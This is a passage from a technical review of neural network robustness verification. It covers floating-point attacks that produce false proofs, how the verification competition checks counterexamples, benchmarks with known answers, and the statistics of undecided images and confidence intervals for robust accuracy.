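In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found such counterexamples for MIPVerify, the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, using adversarial training with the stability term of Xiao and colleagues. MIPVerify proved 94.63% of the MNIST images robust at ε = 0.1 and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images robust at ε = 2/255. They drew 32 images at random from each proved set and attacked each image on five implementations of convolution, two for CPUs and three for GPUs.

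The attack has three steps:

1. Darken the image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust, so that lowering the brightness factor by another 10<sup>−7</sup> or less makes the proof fail.
2. Use the verifier to find a point in the allowed region where the correct class has almost the smallest possible margin.
3. Make random changes of at most 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> to small patches of that point without leaving the allowed region. Keep each change that lowers the margin as the implementation under attack computes it.

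If the computed margin drops below zero, the network misclassifies an image even though the verifier has ruled out such an error. This happened in 82 of 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded most often against the implementation that used Winograd convolution, a faster method with larger rounding errors, with 7 successes on the 32 MNIST images and 25 on the 32 CIFAR-10 images.

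Jia and Rinard moved each image to the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so these counts are not an error rate for verified accuracy. The third step always worked when the starting margin was below 8.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> and never when it was above 3.2 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. Unmodified test images with margins well above that should be safe from this attack. I expect most proved images have such margins, but the study did not count them.

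The incomplete verifier CROWN was more conservative, proving 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds leave room for rounding errors. Jia and Rinard could still get false robustness proofs from it by choosing the network's weights themselves. They also reject the fix of verifying at 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999, because the error isn't guaranteed to be smaller than the difference.

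One remedy is to avoid floating-point arithmetic. Jia and Rinard's *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) verifies networks whose weights and activations are restricted to a few whole-number values. Its verifier was 338 to 2,441 times faster on these networks than an exact verifier on real-valued networks of the same architecture, usually with comparable verified accuracy. Another remedy is to verify the program code itself, but the tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools got 11% right and 3% wrong, and did not settle the rest.

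### How the 2026 competition checks counterexamples

Running the network on a counterexample is a simple check, but the result can depend on the machine. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that the same counterexample could violate a specification on one machine and satisfy it on another. They scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to 10<sup>−6</sup>. The tolerance raised the number of incorrect results from 55 to 437 for SobolBox and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT. Every additional incorrect result was a proof that had counted as correct without the tolerance.

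A tolerance for counterexamples can make two contradictory answers correct. Suppose the correct class's smallest margin over all allowed perturbations is 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. The network is robust, so a verifier that proves robustness is correct. But with a tolerance of 10<sup>−6</sup>, the point with that margin counts as a violation, so a tool that submits it as a counterexample is also correct. The same can happen if the tolerance lets a pixel move slightly beyond ε.

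Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter check that replaced this in 2026. The submitted input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organizers ignore the output that the tool reports and recompute it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on an ordinary processor. There are then three possible outcomes:

| Recomputed output | Points for the tool | Can it refute another tool's proof? |
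|---|---|---|
| Violates the property exactly | 10 | Yes |
| Violates it only with a tolerance of 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10 | No |
| Does not violate it even with the tolerance | −150 | No |

The tolerance is a hundred times larger than in 2025, but it does less damage because a near miss cannot overturn a proof. Two tools can still give opposite answers and both score. A study that computes robust accuracy should therefore not lower its upper bound because of a near miss. An image with a near miss remains undecided if no verifier has proved it robust.

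Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the recomputed output is itself rounded. Keeping the software fixed makes the check reproducible, but a borderline case could still get a different verdict in another environment.

### Incorrect results in 2026

The competition report lists "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. These are the main-track counts, next to the number of problems each tool solved. SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU are benchmarks with known answers, and safeNLP consists of text classifiers.

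| Tool | Solved | Incorrect or missing counterexample | On safeNLP | On SoundnessBench or SAT ReLU | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 86 | 8 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 54 | 0 | 4 |
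| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 661 | 42 | 252 |

The category includes both false proofs, which inflate verified accuracy, and claimed counterexamples that are missing or fail the check, which do not affect it. The totals combine the two, so the share of NeuralSAT's claimed proofs that are false could be anywhere from zero, if all 94 of its penalties were for bad counterexamples, to about 5.4%, if all were for false proofs.

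Agate, an early prototype, drew 18 penalties on a benchmark of 21 problems, and at least five of them must have been for bad counterexamples. Other tools proved that 8 of the 21 problems have no counterexample, so at least five of the penalties fell on problems where a claimed proof would have been right.

CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and Challenging Certified Training are the benchmarks that most resemble a study of robust accuracy. Agate was the only tool penalized on them, with three penalties. This is mildly reassuring, but a false proof there is penalized only if some tool finds a counterexample.

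### Test problems with known answers

Planting counterexamples removes the need for another tool to find them. To build SoundnessBench, Zhou and colleagues picked a point near the edge of each allowed region and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while also using adversarial training to make the network robust elsewhere so that attacks would not find the point. They then discarded every planted counterexample found by strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. They mixed in ordinary problems so that developers could not assume that every proof was false.

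The benchmark's networks are small, with 10 to 75 input values, because larger ones would cause timeouts instead of exposing bugs. A verifier that passes may still have bugs in layers or settings that the benchmark doesn't cover. Most of the false proofs came from less common components such as average pooling and transformers, and none came from the plain ReLU networks.

In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on a new version of SoundnessBench, which its own team had proposed. The SAT ReLU benchmark instead turns 100 logic formulas, half of which have a solution, into networks. The right answer is known from the start, so the benchmark can catch both false proofs and false claims of a counterexample.

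### Proofs that a separate program can check

Test problems can expose a faulty verifier, but they don't confirm its proof for a particular image. The verifier can write out that proof for a simpler program to check. The proof follows the branch-and-bound tree and gives, for each case, a combination of inequalities that leads to a contradiction.

In the toy network from the first section, when the output is $-(x_1 + x_2)$, a counterexample would need $x_1 + x_2 \ge 5$. Adding the input limits $x_1 \le 2$ and $x_2 \le 2$ gives $x_1 + x_2 \le 4$, so this case contains none. The checker only has to add up the inequalities and confirm that the cases cover every possibility, regardless of how the verifier chose the splits.

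*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes this approach for Marabou. If rounding leads the verifier to a false proof, the check fails for one of the cases and the user gets a warning. The checker can have faults too, and Marabou's original checker used floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a language that also let the developers prove the checker correct.

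The main drawback of producing proofs is slower verification. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the proofs take up a lot of memory and that users must switch off some of the verifier's optimizations to produce them. With a fixed time limit, this can leave more images undecided and lower verified accuracy. The method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) cuts proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but makes verification take 7% to 20% longer. A related verifier, described in *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), writes proofs in a standard format that an independent checker can read, and most of its proofs passed the check.

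Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Even a correct proof about the real-number network does not account for rounding in the deployed program.

### When two verifiers disagree

In the competition, a tool that claims a counterexample must show that it is valid. A valid counterexample overrides any proof, and otherwise the proof stands. A study of robust accuracy can apply the same rule to each image, moving it from the proved group to the broken group if it has an exact counterexample. Such a counterexample also casts doubt on the verifier's other proofs, especially for networks with the same kinds of layers, so reclassifying that one image is not enough.

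The rule cannot catch a false proof if no tool finds a counterexample. The 2026 competition reused the vision transformer benchmark from 2023, and the tool ACT proved all 200 problems. The runner-up, α,β-CROWN, proved 123, and no tool found a counterexample. ACT may well be right, but the scores would be the same if it were wrong. A cautious study could count a proof only if a second verifier with separate code confirms it or a proof checker accepts it. The 77 problems that α,β-CROWN did not prove would then stay undecided until their proofs were confirmed in one of these ways.

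## Why undecided images cannot be dropped or guessed

When a verifier stops with $T$ of $N$ images undecided, a study has to choose how those images enter its reported figure. Suppose that a share $p = K/T$ of them is in fact robust. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{R + pT}{N},$$

and every treatment of the undecided images amounts to choosing a value for $p$.

| Treatment | Value of $p$ | Reported figure |
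|---|---|---|
| Count them as not robust | 0 | Verified accuracy, $R/N$ |
| Count them as robust | 1 | Upper bound, $(R+T)/N$ |
| Drop them | $R/(R+A)$ | $R/(R+A)$ |
| Estimate their status | A guess from other evidence | $(R+pT)/N$ |

The first two treatments give the bounds on robust accuracy. Dropping and estimating each give a single number between those bounds, which is correct only if the corresponding value of $p$ is correct.

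A paper's wording can obscure how it counts undecided images. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) counts a network as "empirically robust" on an image if neither a 40-step PGD attack nor the attacks inside branch and bound find a counterexample. The label applies to undecided images as well as proved ones, so the resulting share is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

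### What dropping does to the figure

For Xiao and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, the verifier proved 19 of 100 images robust, showed that 4 were not and left 77 undecided. Dropping the 77 gives a robust accuracy of 19 out of 23, or 83%. The robust accuracy on all 100 images could be anywhere from 19%, if none of the undecided images are robust, to 96%, if all of them are.

The 83% looks like an ordinary test result, but it is based on fewer than a quarter of the images. Checking it against the two bounds can't expose the error, because a figure calculated this way always lies between them. If $v$ is the figure after dropping, $t = T/N$ is the undecided share, and $p$ is the fraction of undecided images that are robust, the figure is too high by $t(v-p)$. Here it could be 64 points too high if none of the undecided images are robust, or 13 points too low if all of them are.

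Dropping timeouts does little harm when they are rare, because leaving out 1% of cases can shift a percentage by at most one point. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a study of how to find the parts of a network responsible for its behaviour, gave α,β-CROWN 45 seconds of branching per query. It reported robustness statistics only on batches where verification of a sampling-based baseline had reached a verdict. Timeouts in the main results made up 1% of cases on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6% on a traffic-sign dataset and 5% on TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing task.

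Dropping even a few per cent of the images can change a ranking. For Xiao and colleagues' pair of MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, the verifier left 5.84% of the images undecided for the control network and 1.02% for the stability-trained one. If the undecided images are dropped, the control network leads by 82.8% to 81.5%, but by verified accuracy it trails by 77.99% to 80.68%. The bounds do not settle which network is more robust, and a reader who saw only the figures after dropping would not know that.

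The figure also depends on whether the verifier is better at finding proofs or counterexamples. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) tested a search for counterexamples inside branch and bound on 360 problems. Allowing the search six rejected moves before giving up, instead of one, increased the counterexamples found from 192 to 207 and reduced the proofs from 91 to 89. Proofs therefore fell from 32.2% to 30.1% of decided problems, although the problems and networks were the same.

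### Which images stay undecided

Verification tends to take longest on correctly classified images for which the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction is close to ε in size. If that perturbation is much larger than ε, the correct class keeps a comfortable margin, so even loose bounds may prove robustness. If it is much smaller, an attack usually finds a counterexample quickly.

Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, used this pattern to build hard test problems. A small radius fixes most ReLUs as on or off, which makes the proof easy, and a large one can make counterexamples easy to find. The hardest radii leave many ReLUs unstable. For each image, Lu and Kumar ran a binary search for a radius at which an existing verifier could prove robustness only slowly or not at all within 3,600 seconds. The verifier took up to 800 seconds on 467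 of the resulting problems, between 800 and 2,400 on 773, and longer on 426, of which 41% timed out. A robustness study holds the radius constant and varies the image, but the same mechanism should apply.

Timeouts have causes besides closeness to ε. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) built problems whose robustness is proved mathematically, so the right answer is known before any verifier runs. Verifiers still slowed down or timed out as the bounds they relied on became looser. The share of unstable ReLUs also mattered, in combination with other properties of the problem. A robust image can therefore stay undecided because the network is hard to bound, like the 372 images that another verifier proved robust on Tjeng and colleagues' 500-unit network.

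The kind of problem left undecided also depends on the verifier. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* compared its method with the verifier ERAN, giving each two threads and an hour per problem. Both quickly settled most problems that had no counterexample, but the new method solved many more of those that had one, so ERAN's undecided problems were disproportionately ones where the property failed. A verifier with a strong search for counterexamples but weak bounds would instead leave disproportionately many problems where the property holds.

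Verifiers leave some images undecided without running for the full time limit. Manino and colleagues recorded when their software verifiers returned each verdict, with a limit of 900 seconds. Correct verdicts arrived fairly evenly over the whole period. More than half of the inconclusive ones were timeouts, but almost a third came in the first few seconds, which they attribute to tools rejecting problems outright. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) set a limit of 1,800 seconds but stopped a run early when a timeout looked likely, so some of its undecided images were only predicted to time out. It helps to record the reason for each undecided result, because a rejection caused by an unsupported layer affects every image alike, whereas timeouts and predicted timeouts occur on the hard images.

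### How many survivors of an attack are robust

A failed attack does not prove that an undecided image is robust, though the most tempting guess is that it probably is. For the network with 77 undecided images, PGD accuracy on a larger set of images was 95.04%, which might suggest that nearly all 77 are robust.

We can test this guess against Tjeng and colleagues' results. On five of their networks, PGD and an earlier incomplete verifier together left some images undecided, and the complete verifier then settled all of them. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages, on 10,000 MNIST images per network.

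| Network | ε | PGD failed | Earlier verifier proved robust | Undecided | Undecided and not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 9,097 | 8,459 | 638 | 71 (11%) |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 9,589 | 9,418 | 171 | 27 (16%) |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 9,046 | 8,250 | 796 | 114 (14%) |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 7,730 | 6,497 | 1,233 | 309 (25%) |
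| Small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 6,078 | 3,751 | 2,327 | 976 (42%) |

On every network, most of the undecided images were robust, but at ε = 0.4 guessing that they all were would have been wrong for 42% of them. Among images the network classified correctly without perturbation, PGD missed 43% of those that had a counterexample at that radius, compared with 11% for the same architecture at ε = 0.1. Each convolutional network was trained for its own radius, so the rise reflects a different network as well as a larger ε.

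PGD misses counterexamples most often when the smallest successful perturbation is close to ε. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that this is because few of its random starting points then lead to a counterexample. They add that someone could exploit this by training a network whose counterexamples lie just inside the limit, so that it looks robust under PGD. Verifiers also tend to time out on these borderline images, so a failed attack is weakest as evidence of robustness on the images for which a study most needs that evidence.

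Stronger attacks have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* first used AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, to find the smallest radius at which it could break each of 120 MNIST cases. The verifier then looked for counterexamples at smaller and smaller radii, with a 30-minute limit. It found one at a smaller radius than AutoAttack had in 53.3% of the cases, and the median reduction in those cases was 22%.

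*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests this more directly. They attacked all 10,000 test images for each of several networks with AutoAttack and two versions of PGD, each with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps, then ran α,β-CROWN on the images that survived. On six adversarially trained networks, 3,200 images remained that no attack had broken and no verifier had proved robust. They ran their new attack, which searches over the on/off states of the ReLUs instead of over the pixels, for up to an hour per image.

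| Network | Undecided before the new attack | Broken by the new attack | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 47 | 20 | 27 |
| MNIST B | 616 | 32 | 584 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 151 | 3 | 148 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 265 | 1 | 264 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 914 | 6 | 908 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 1,207 | 26 | 1,181 |

On network A, at least 43% of the images that had survived everything else were not robust. On the four CIFAR-10 networks, the new attack broke only 36 of 2,537 images, but more may not be robust, since the rest stayed undecided. Zhang and colleagues tried six more attacks on the 3,200 images, and the best of them broke 7, while the new attack broke 88. Attacks that search over pixels evidently tend to miss the same images, so many failed attacks are weaker evidence of robustness than their number suggests.

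Zhang and colleagues' results also show what became of some images that Tjeng and colleagues had left undecided. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks are the same in both studies, and newer verifiers closed almost the whole gap on them. If all the verdicts are correct, subtracting the older counts from the newer ones gives the fate of the old undecided images:

| Network | Undecided in Tjeng and colleagues | Later found robust | Later found not robust | Still undecided |
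|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, ε = 2/255 | 36 | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| Residual, ε = 8/255 | 31 | 3 | 27 | 1 |

PGD had failed on all 67 of these images. Guessing that they were robust would have been right for 35 out of 36 on one network and wrong for at least 27 out of 31 on the other. These are small numbers from two networks, but they show that a value of $p$ from one network can't be assumed to hold for another without checking.

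### What it would take to narrow the interval

Statisticians have the same problem when some people do not answer a survey. The economist Charles Manski developed an approach to it called partial identification. Without assumptions about the missing answers, the data support only an interval as wide as the share of answers that are missing. Stronger assumptions narrow the interval, but the conclusion is then only as credible as those assumptions.

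A larger sample does not narrow the bounds if the missing share stays the same. If Xiao and colleagues had run their verifier on all 10,000 images and again left 77% undecided, the bounds would still have been 77 points apart. Unlike in a survey, more computing can recover a missing answer in verification. Researchers can also resolve a random sample of the undecided images to measure $p$ instead of assuming it.

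For the 100-image example, these assumptions would narrow the interval as follows:

| Assumption about the 77 undecided images | Robust accuracy | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19–96% | None beyond correct verdicts |
| At least half are robust | 57.5–96% | A measured robust share for undecided images of the same network, with the same attack and verifier |
| They are robust no more often than the decided images | 19–82.6% | Proof that hard images on this network fail more often than easy ones |
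| They are robust exactly as often as the decided images | 82.6% | A reason why the verifier's timeouts have nothing to do with robustness |

Dropping the undecided images assumes the last row, which is false for both of Tjeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. On the convolutional network, 50% of the decided images were robust, compared with 97% of the undecided ones. On the residual network, the shares were 22% and at most 13%. Misclassified images explain part of the difference, because they need no search and so are always among the decided ones. But even among correctly classified images, where the decided shares were 82% and 84%, the undecided images were more often robust on the convolutional network and much less often robust on the residual one. The assumption in the third row therefore fails on the convolutional network, and the one in the second row fails on the residual network.

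One could also assume that undecided images resemble those the verifier settled just before the time limit. To support this, a study would need to record the verdict and run time of every image, and run the verifier longer on some undecided images to check that the mix of verdicts does not change after the limit.

Evidence can also come from a similar network that is easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues simplified the 500-unit network by setting the smallest 80% of weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero. Ordinary error barely changed, from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the undecided share fell from 16.45% to 3.23%. The simplified network's robust accuracy lies between 81.74% and 84.97%. If the original network's robust accuracy were in the same range, at least three-quarters of its 1,645 undecided images would be robust. That is a reasonable conjecture, but removing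 weights can change which images are robust. A study that relied on it would first have to compare the two networks on the images the verifier had decided for both, and those would be the easier ones.

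## Verifying a sample of the test set

Verifying every image in a test set can take months, so some studies run the verifier on only part of it. Xiao and colleagues did this for their largest networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verifier took an average of 402 seconds to set up each problem before searching. Setting up all 10,000 problems one after another would have taken about 46 days, so they stopped after the first 1,000 images.

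Verifying only a sample of the test set introduces sampling error, so a range for robust accuracy has to allow for that error as well as the gap that undecided images leave between the lower and upper bounds.

### How studies choose images

Studies with enough computing time use the whole test set. Tjeng and colleagues did this, as did Kaulen and colleagues, who spent more than 1,300 hours verifying the ten networks that one training method produced for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

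A common shortcut is to verify only the first images in the test file. Xiao and colleagues used the first 100 images for their slowest network and the first 1,000 for the large ones. The denominator is then 100 or 1,000, including misclassified images. This works like a random sample if the order of the file is unrelated to how hard the images are. But MNIST's documentation describes the first 5,000 test images as cleaner and easier than the last 5,000. Results for the first 1,000 MNIST images are therefore probably too high for the full test set, and a confidence interval doesn't measure that bias.

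Other studies reuse the images of an earlier paper. The earlier comparison of six CIFAR-10 networks used the first 200 test images because results from an older verifier already existed for them. That verifier took two to three hours per problem, and running it again on all 200 images would have taken 5,400 hours on one graphics processor. Reusing images makes verifiers directly comparable, but anything unusual about those 200 images affects every later paper's results, so five papers that agree on them provide no more evidence about the other 9,800 images than one paper does.

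A study that samples only correctly classified images has to multiply the proportion verified by ordinary accuracy to get verified accuracy. Measuring ordinary accuracy on the whole test set takes little compute. This approach can improve precision, because misclassified images need no verification. Suppose a network classifies 83.54% of 10,000 images correctly, and the verifier proves robustness for 79% of a random 835 of the correctly classified images. The estimated verified accuracy is 0.8354 × 79%, or 66.0%. A random sample of 1,000 from all the images would also require verifying about 835, but the margin of error would be about a quarter wider.

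Choosing images after seeing which runs finish is riskier, because the choice depends on the outcome. Leaving out timeouts matters most where they are common. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* left them out, and its timeout rate averaged 8.6% on the aircraft-taxiing task when the tolerance varied. Competition benchmarks select problems by difficulty, so the share that a verifier solves reflects the verifier's performance and can't be converted into robust accuracy.

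The safest choice is to draw images at random and publish their numbers so that others can repeat the run. Jia and Rinard's random samples included only images that had been proven robust, so they do not measure robust accuracy.

### Confidence intervals for one share

Robustness papers seldom give a confidence interval that accounts for their choice of images. Xiao and colleagues give none for their samples of 100 and 1,000. Kaulen and colleagues include error bars, but these show variation between three training runs with different random seeds. The largest standard deviation was 0.5 points, and they disregard differences from earlier results that are smaller than this.

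*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) derives a confidence interval for test-set accuracy, but the interval corrects for wrong certificates on a fixed set of images, not for the choice of images. The paper's classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. The certifier estimates that vote from random samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. A complete verifier's proofs don't depend on chance, so they don't need a correction for wrong certificates.

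For the choice of images, the calculation is the one that pollsters use. If a verifier proves $k$ of $n$ randomly chosen images robust, the observed share is $\hat p = k/n$ and the simplest 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

This interval works well when the sample is large and the share is near 50%. It fails at the extremes. If the verifier proves all 100 sampled images robust, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data with known true shares. They studied language model evaluations, but the same mathematics applies to any list of yes-or-no results. With 100 items, the simple 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

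The Wilson interval corrects most of this. It contains every true share $p$ for which the observed $\hat p$ would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from $p$ instead of $\hat p$. With $z = 1.96$, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

*How to Learn a Model Checker* (2017), which trains classifiers to predict whether a system can reach an unsafe state, uses this interval because it is more reliable when accuracy is close to 100% and error rates are close to 0.

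The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the share at which $k$ or more proofs would occur with probability 2.5%, and its upper limit is the share at which $k$ or fewer would. It contains the true value at least 95% of the time for every sample size, but it is usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Python library SciPy calculates the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals.

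Suppose a verifier proves 120 of 200 random images robust, or 60%:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Simple formula | 53.2–66.8% |
| Wilson | 53.1–66.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 52.9–66.8% |

The choice hardly matters here. It matters more for small samples, and for networks with a robust accuracy near 0% or 100%.

In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, the best certified accuracy for MNIST at ε = 0.1 is 96.60%, from Matthew Mirman and colleagues, ahead of Eric Wong and colleagues' 96.33%. Xiao and colleagues note that the 96.60% was measured on 500 images instead of 10,000. Its Wilson interval runs from 94.6% to 97.9%, and the lead of 0.27 points amounts to one or two images out of 500.

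### The test set or the data distribution

A sample can estimate the share of robust images either in the test set or in the data distribution, meaning all the images that the same source could produce.

If the test set is the target, a sample that covers much of it leaves less to guess. The margin of error shrinks by the finite-population correction,

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the size of the test set and $n$ the size of the sample. For a share near 60% and a test set of 10,000 images, the 95% margins are:

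| Images verified | Margin for the data distribution | Margin for the test set |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.8 points | ±6.7 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | ±2.9 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | ±1.0 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | 0 |

The correction barely matters for small samples. When the sample is all 10,000 test images, it removes the sampling error, but only for claims about those images. A claim about new images still has a margin of error of about one percentage point.

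That margin is also valid only if the test set played no part in building the network. Kaulen and colleagues point out that tuning on the test set is common in certified training, and they did the same to stay comparable with earlier work. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 tuning on images held back from the training set. At 2/255, for every network from this second round, a network from the first round had a better trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy on the test set. Tuning on the test set therefore makes results look better than they would on new images. A confidence interval does not account for this bias, and verifying more test images does not reduce it.

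Claims about a training method also need to account for variation between training runs, because an interval based on images describes one trained network, and training again with the same settings would produce a different network. Kaulen and colleagues found a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points between runs, about as large as the standard error from a sample of 10,000 images (0.49 points for a share of 60%).

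### Putting sampling error around both bounds

When some images in a sample are undecided, the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy are both estimates. A 95% range for robust accuracy can run from the lower Wilson limit for the share of images proved robust to the upper Wilson limit for the share not yet broken. Each limit fails at most about 2.5% of the time, so the range misses the true robust accuracy at most about 5% of the time.

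For example, on Xiao and colleagues' large CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the verifier proved 414 of the first 1,000 images robust and could neither prove nor break another 96. Robust accuracy on those 1,000 images is therefore between 41.4% and 51.0%. The Wilson interval is 38.4–44.5% for the lower bound and 47.9–54.1% for the upper bound. The outer ends give a range of 38.4–54.1%, which is 15.7 points wide. The undecided images account for 9.6 of these points and sampling for the other 6.1.

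The same calculation for all five of their large networks, treating the first 1,000 images as a random sample, gives:

| Test | Bounds on the 1,000 images | 95% range with sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.6% (exact) | 94.1–96.7% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 89.1–90.4% | 87.0–92.1% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 59.6–83.7% | 56.5–85.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 41.4–51.0% | 38.4–54.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 19.8–25.2% | 17.4–28.0% |

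For MNIST at 0.1, the verifier decided every image, so the whole range comes from sampling and only a larger sample would narrow it. At 0.3, undecided images account for 24.1 of the range's 29.4 points, so a larger sample would hardly narrow it. The MNIST rows are also biased by an unknown amount because the first half of the test set is easier.

These ranges are slightly cautious. If the gap is much wider than the sampling error, a true value near one end has almost no chance of falling outside the limit at the other end. A study that needs only 95% coverage can then let each limit fail 5% of the time, using 1.645 instead of 1.96. For the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, this narrows the range to 38.9–53.6%. The narrower range is not safe when the gap is small, and with no gap it would contain the true value only about 90% of the time.

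### More images or more time

With a fixed amount of computing, a study can verify many images briefly or fewer images for longer. Verifying more images reduces the sampling error, but halving the error takes four times as many images. A longer time limit per image narrows the gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy, but all the extra time goes to images that the verifier could not finish within the shorter limit.

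Kaulen and colleagues trained ten networks with MTL-IBP, a method that combines interval bounds with adversarial training. Verifying all ten on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, or 47.2 seconds per image on average. With a limit of 100 seconds, it took 208 hours, or 7.5 seconds per image.

The average times also bound the share of undecided images. Each timeout at the 100-second limit takes 100 seconds, so an average of 7.5 seconds means that at most 7.5% of the images timed out. Raising the limit to 1,000 seconds added an average of 39.7 seconds per image. Each image undecided at 100 seconds added at most 900 seconds, so at least 4.4% of the images were undecided at that point. Each image still undecided at 1,000 seconds added the full 900, so at most 4.4% remained undecided.

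Suppose, within those limits, that 6% of the images are undecided after 100 seconds and 4% after 1,000. Let the bounds on the full test set be 63–69% with the short limit and 64–68% with the long one. With about 21 hours of computing, a study can verify all 10,000 images with the short limit or about 1,590 with the long one. The simple formula gives these 95% ranges:

| | 10,000 images, 100 s each | 1,590 images, 1,000 s each |
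|---|---|---|
| Bounds without sampling error | 63.0–69.0% | 64.0–68.0% |
| Range for the test set | 63.0–69.0% | 61.8–70.1% |
| Range for the data distribution | 62.1–69.9% | 61.6–70.3% |

The short limit gives the narrower range for both targets, although the difference is small for the data distribution. With a tenth of the budget, the short limit's range for the data distribution is clearly narrower. It covers 1,000 images and gives about 60–72%, while the long limit covers only 159 images and gives about 57–75%. With 131 hours, however, the long limit covers the whole test set and gives 64–68%. The short limit cannot use the extra hours because it has no images left to verify.

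A study should generally add images until the sampling error is small compared with the gap, and only then raise the time limit. It can also run the verifier briefly on every image, keep all the verdicts and spend the remaining time on the undecided images, rather than choose a single limit in advance.

### Following up a random part of the undecided images

If there are too many undecided images to run them all for longer, a study can do so for a random sample of them. Survey researchers call this two-phase sampling. Smith (2006), in *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, describes it as selecting some of the people who did not respond for intensive follow-up. The idea goes back to the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, who recommended it for mail surveys in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946, reprinted in 2004) to reduce the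 variance and especially the bias that missing answers cause.

The same design works for undecided images. Suppose a first run on $n$ images proves $R$ robust and leaves $T$ undecided. The study draws $m$ of the $T$ at random and runs them far longer. If that proves $r$ of them robust and breaks the rest, the estimate of robust accuracy is

$$\frac{R}{n} + \frac{T}{n}\cdot\frac{r}{m}.$$

The second term applies the robust share of the follow-up sample to all the undecided images. That share is the missing value $p$ from the previous section, now measured instead of assumed.

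The narrower CIFAR-10 network that Ladner and colleagues describe, at 2/255, had 6,604 proofs and 658 timeouts on 10,000 images, so the bounds are 66.04% and 72.62%. Suppose, as an invented example, that a study draws 60 of the 658 images, lets the verifier run for up to ten hours on each, and obtains 45 proofs and 15 counterexamples. The estimate is

$$0.6604 + 0.0658 \times \frac{45}{60} = 0.7098,$$

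or 71.0%. The follow-up takes at most 600 hours, while running all 658 images for ten hours could take 6,580.

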